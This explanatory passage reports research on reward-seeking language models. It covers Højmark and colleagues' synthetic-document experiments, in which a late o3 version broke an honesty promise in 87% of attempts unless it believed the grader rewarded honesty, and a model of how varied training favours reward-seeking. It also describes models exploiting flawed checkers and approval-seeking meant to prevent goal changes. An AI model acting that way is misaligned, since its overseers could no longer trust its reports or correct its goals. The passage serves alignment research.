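Such a model has a proxy goal quite unlike running right or going to a corner. Højmark and colleagues call it reward-seeking, meaning the degree to which a model represents its grader and its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour. A model can earn high reward without being a reward-seeker, just as an agent in a maze can earn the maximum without any representation of reward.

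Every other proxy in the mazes and games had distinguishing levels that training could use. This one doesn't, which follows from the definition. Let $R$ be the true reward and $\hat R$ the reward that the checker gives. For a reward-seeker, $\hat R$ is the proxy goal. Wherever the checker is right, the two are equal, so they have the same best policies:

$$\hat R = R \;\Rightarrow\; \arg\max_{\pi} V^{\hat R}(\pi;\theta) = \arg\max_{\pi} V^{R}(\pi;\theta)$$

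Every policy that is optimal under the proxy is then also optimal under the true goal, so the level is non-distinguishing.

The two goals can only come apart in a level where the checker is wrong. But training computes regret from the checker's reward. For a reward-seeker with policy $\pi$ that does as well as possible,

$$\max_{\pi'} V^{\hat R}(\pi';\theta) - V^{\hat R}(\pi;\theta) = 0$$

however badly it does under the true goal. So a level that distinguishes reward-seeking from the true goal necessarily breaks the reward condition, and a richer generator can't get round this. Repairing the checker turns the level into an ordinary one, in which the reward-seeker behaves well again. A second agent for comparison doesn't help either, since no agent can earn more from the checker than a perfect reward-seeker.

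In practice, reward-seekers make mistakes about what their checker rewards, and training can penalise those mistakes. Højmark and colleagues expect continued training to reduce such errors, which would leave a model that predicts its checkers better but still seeks their reward. They conclude that the standard remedy for proxy goals, adding situations in which the proxy and the true goal diverge, may fail for reward-seekers.

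Whether reward-seeking matters depends on where the model is deployed. A reward-seeker does good work when a reliable checker assesses it. With a flawed checker it aims for what looks correct, and with no checker nothing ties its behaviour to what the designer wants. Some reward-seekers might seek approval only to protect another aim, for example by preventing changes to their goals, and would have no reason to continue once nobody could modify them. The definition doesn't separate these from models that want approval for its own sake, because both behave the same way under supervision.

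### Changing beliefs instead of levels

Since altering the task doesn't help, Højmark and colleagues alter what the model believes about its grader. They train two copies of one model on different sets of artificial documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other, the preferences are swapped. According to OpenAI, the documents take forms such as academic papers, news articles and textbooks, written as though the claim were true. The researchers then give both copies the same task and compare their behaviour to see how much the grader's supposed preference influences it.

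The comparison needs two copies because the documents can change behaviour just by drawing attention to a subject. The beliefs go into training documents rather than the prompt because a model might not believe an odd statement in a prompt, or might treat it as a test.

In one task, a model has promised its supervisor to be honest and can finish the job only by breaking the promise. Højmark and colleagues compared an early and a late version of o3 from the same training run, with about 300 attempts for each figure:

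| Version of o3 | Broken promises if the grader rewards finishing | Broken promises if the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version broke the promise in about 87% of attempts before it saw any documents. Learning that the grader rewards honesty made it honest in nine attempts out of ten, and it often stated this choice in its written reasoning. Its honesty seems to depend on what it expects the grader to reward.

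A broader test used 14 sets of coding tasks and matters of style, such as whether to use double quotation marks. On average, the models increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. When the documents described two authorities other than the grader, the models' preference between the two hardly changed, so they weren't simply becoming more responsive to any documents. In a separate experiment, training the open model gpt-oss-120b to exploit its checkers raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

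The trend is clear on average but varies considerably between the coding tasks, and all the versions of o3 come from one training run without safety training. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with automatic checkers, and did not find the effect. Reward-seeking therefore isn't an inevitable result of this kind of training, though it isn't yet clear which difference between the two models explains the different results.

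### Does variety favour reward-seeking?

Varied training is meant to prevent proxy goals, because a trick that works in one kind of level fails in the next, but it could also favour a proxy that works in all of them. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures in training make a trait more or less common. It predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, favours strategies that work across environments, including reward-seeking.

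The blog post *Physics of RL* describes a simple model of this mechanism. In each attempt at a task, the agent either reasons about the reward or uses a local skill, meaning a trick or ability suited to that kind of task. Whichever approach earns more reward becomes more common. Both approaches improve with practice, and either can eventually reach a perfect score. What the agent learns in one environment, including the habit of thinking about reward, partly carries over to others.

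An invented example, simpler than the model in the post, shows how the variety of tasks can determine the outcome. At first, one attempt in a thousand involves reasoning about reward. These attempts succeed 60% of the time and the others 40%, so the odds of reasoning about reward grow by a factor of 60/40 = 1.5 in each round of training. After 10 rounds of practice on one kind of task, the agent's local skill at it works just as well as reasoning about reward, and the advantage disappears. Training always lasts 40 rounds, divided equally among the kinds of task. The habit of reasoning about reward carries over fully from one kind of task to another, but local skills don't carry over at all.

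| Kinds of task | Rounds until local skills catch up | Growth in the odds | Final share of attempts that involve reasoning about reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | about 58 times | 5% |
| 2 | 20 | about 3,300 times | 77% |
| 4 | 40 | about 11 million times | over 99.9% |

Variety here delays the local skills, because each gets less practice, while the general habit of reward-seeking is practised on every task. Variety doesn't make reward-seeking itself any better. If the habit, like the local skills, didn't carry over between kinds of task, its share would end at 5% in every row.

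*Physics of RL* reports a related result for training run to convergence: the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the environments must be before it takes over. The boundary is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot, so making reward-seeking ten times rarer multiplies the required variety by a roughly constant factor. Simulations with environments that differed in difficulty and similarity showed the same general pattern, as long as reward-seeking had an advantage on average and transferred at least as well as local skills.

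The argument depends mostly on those two conditions. If reasoning about reward brings no advantage, the growth factor in the example is 1 and the share stays at one in a thousand, however varied the tasks. (In the full model, reward-seeking can also become dominant without an initial advantage if the agent gets better at it much faster.) Faulty checkers can provide an advantage, since an agent that thinks about its checker is more likely to find the faults. Repairing them should therefore weaken the selection for reward-seeking, even though a repaired level can't expose a reward-seeker. Some advantage might remain with perfect checkers if thinking about the checker helps a model work out what an ambiguous instruction requires.

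The model also treats reward-seeking and local skill as separate, a simplification that could change the outcome. An agent that knows its checker tests for working code still has to know how to program. A reader of the post objected that reward-seeking might then be useless extra effort, and that training would develop the local skill instead. Reward-seeking might also save effort by replacing many special strategies with one general one.

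Other strategies work everywhere too. The same reader pointed out that arithmetic generalises well, and nobody considers it a proxy goal. "Do what the instruction asks" also applies to as many tasks as "do what the checker rewards". Variety should favour both over tricks that work only on some tasks, but it doesn't determine which of the two a model learns. That depends on which was more common when training began and on how often the checkers reward something other than what the instruction asks.

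The existing measurements don't settle the question. The o3 results compare less training with more, but the experimenters didn't vary the number of kinds of task. The growth of reward-seeking in that run fits the prediction about variety, but longer training alone could also explain it.

*Physics of RL* proposes a more direct experiment with small models. Researchers would choose environments in which reasoning about reward brings a known advantage, and train the model to reason this way more often so that the strategy isn't too rare to study. They would then apply reinforcement learning in single environments and in groups of environments, to see whether reward-seeking can start out rarer in the larger groups and still become dominant. To test the prediction for a fixed amount of compute, every group would need the same total training, whatever its size.
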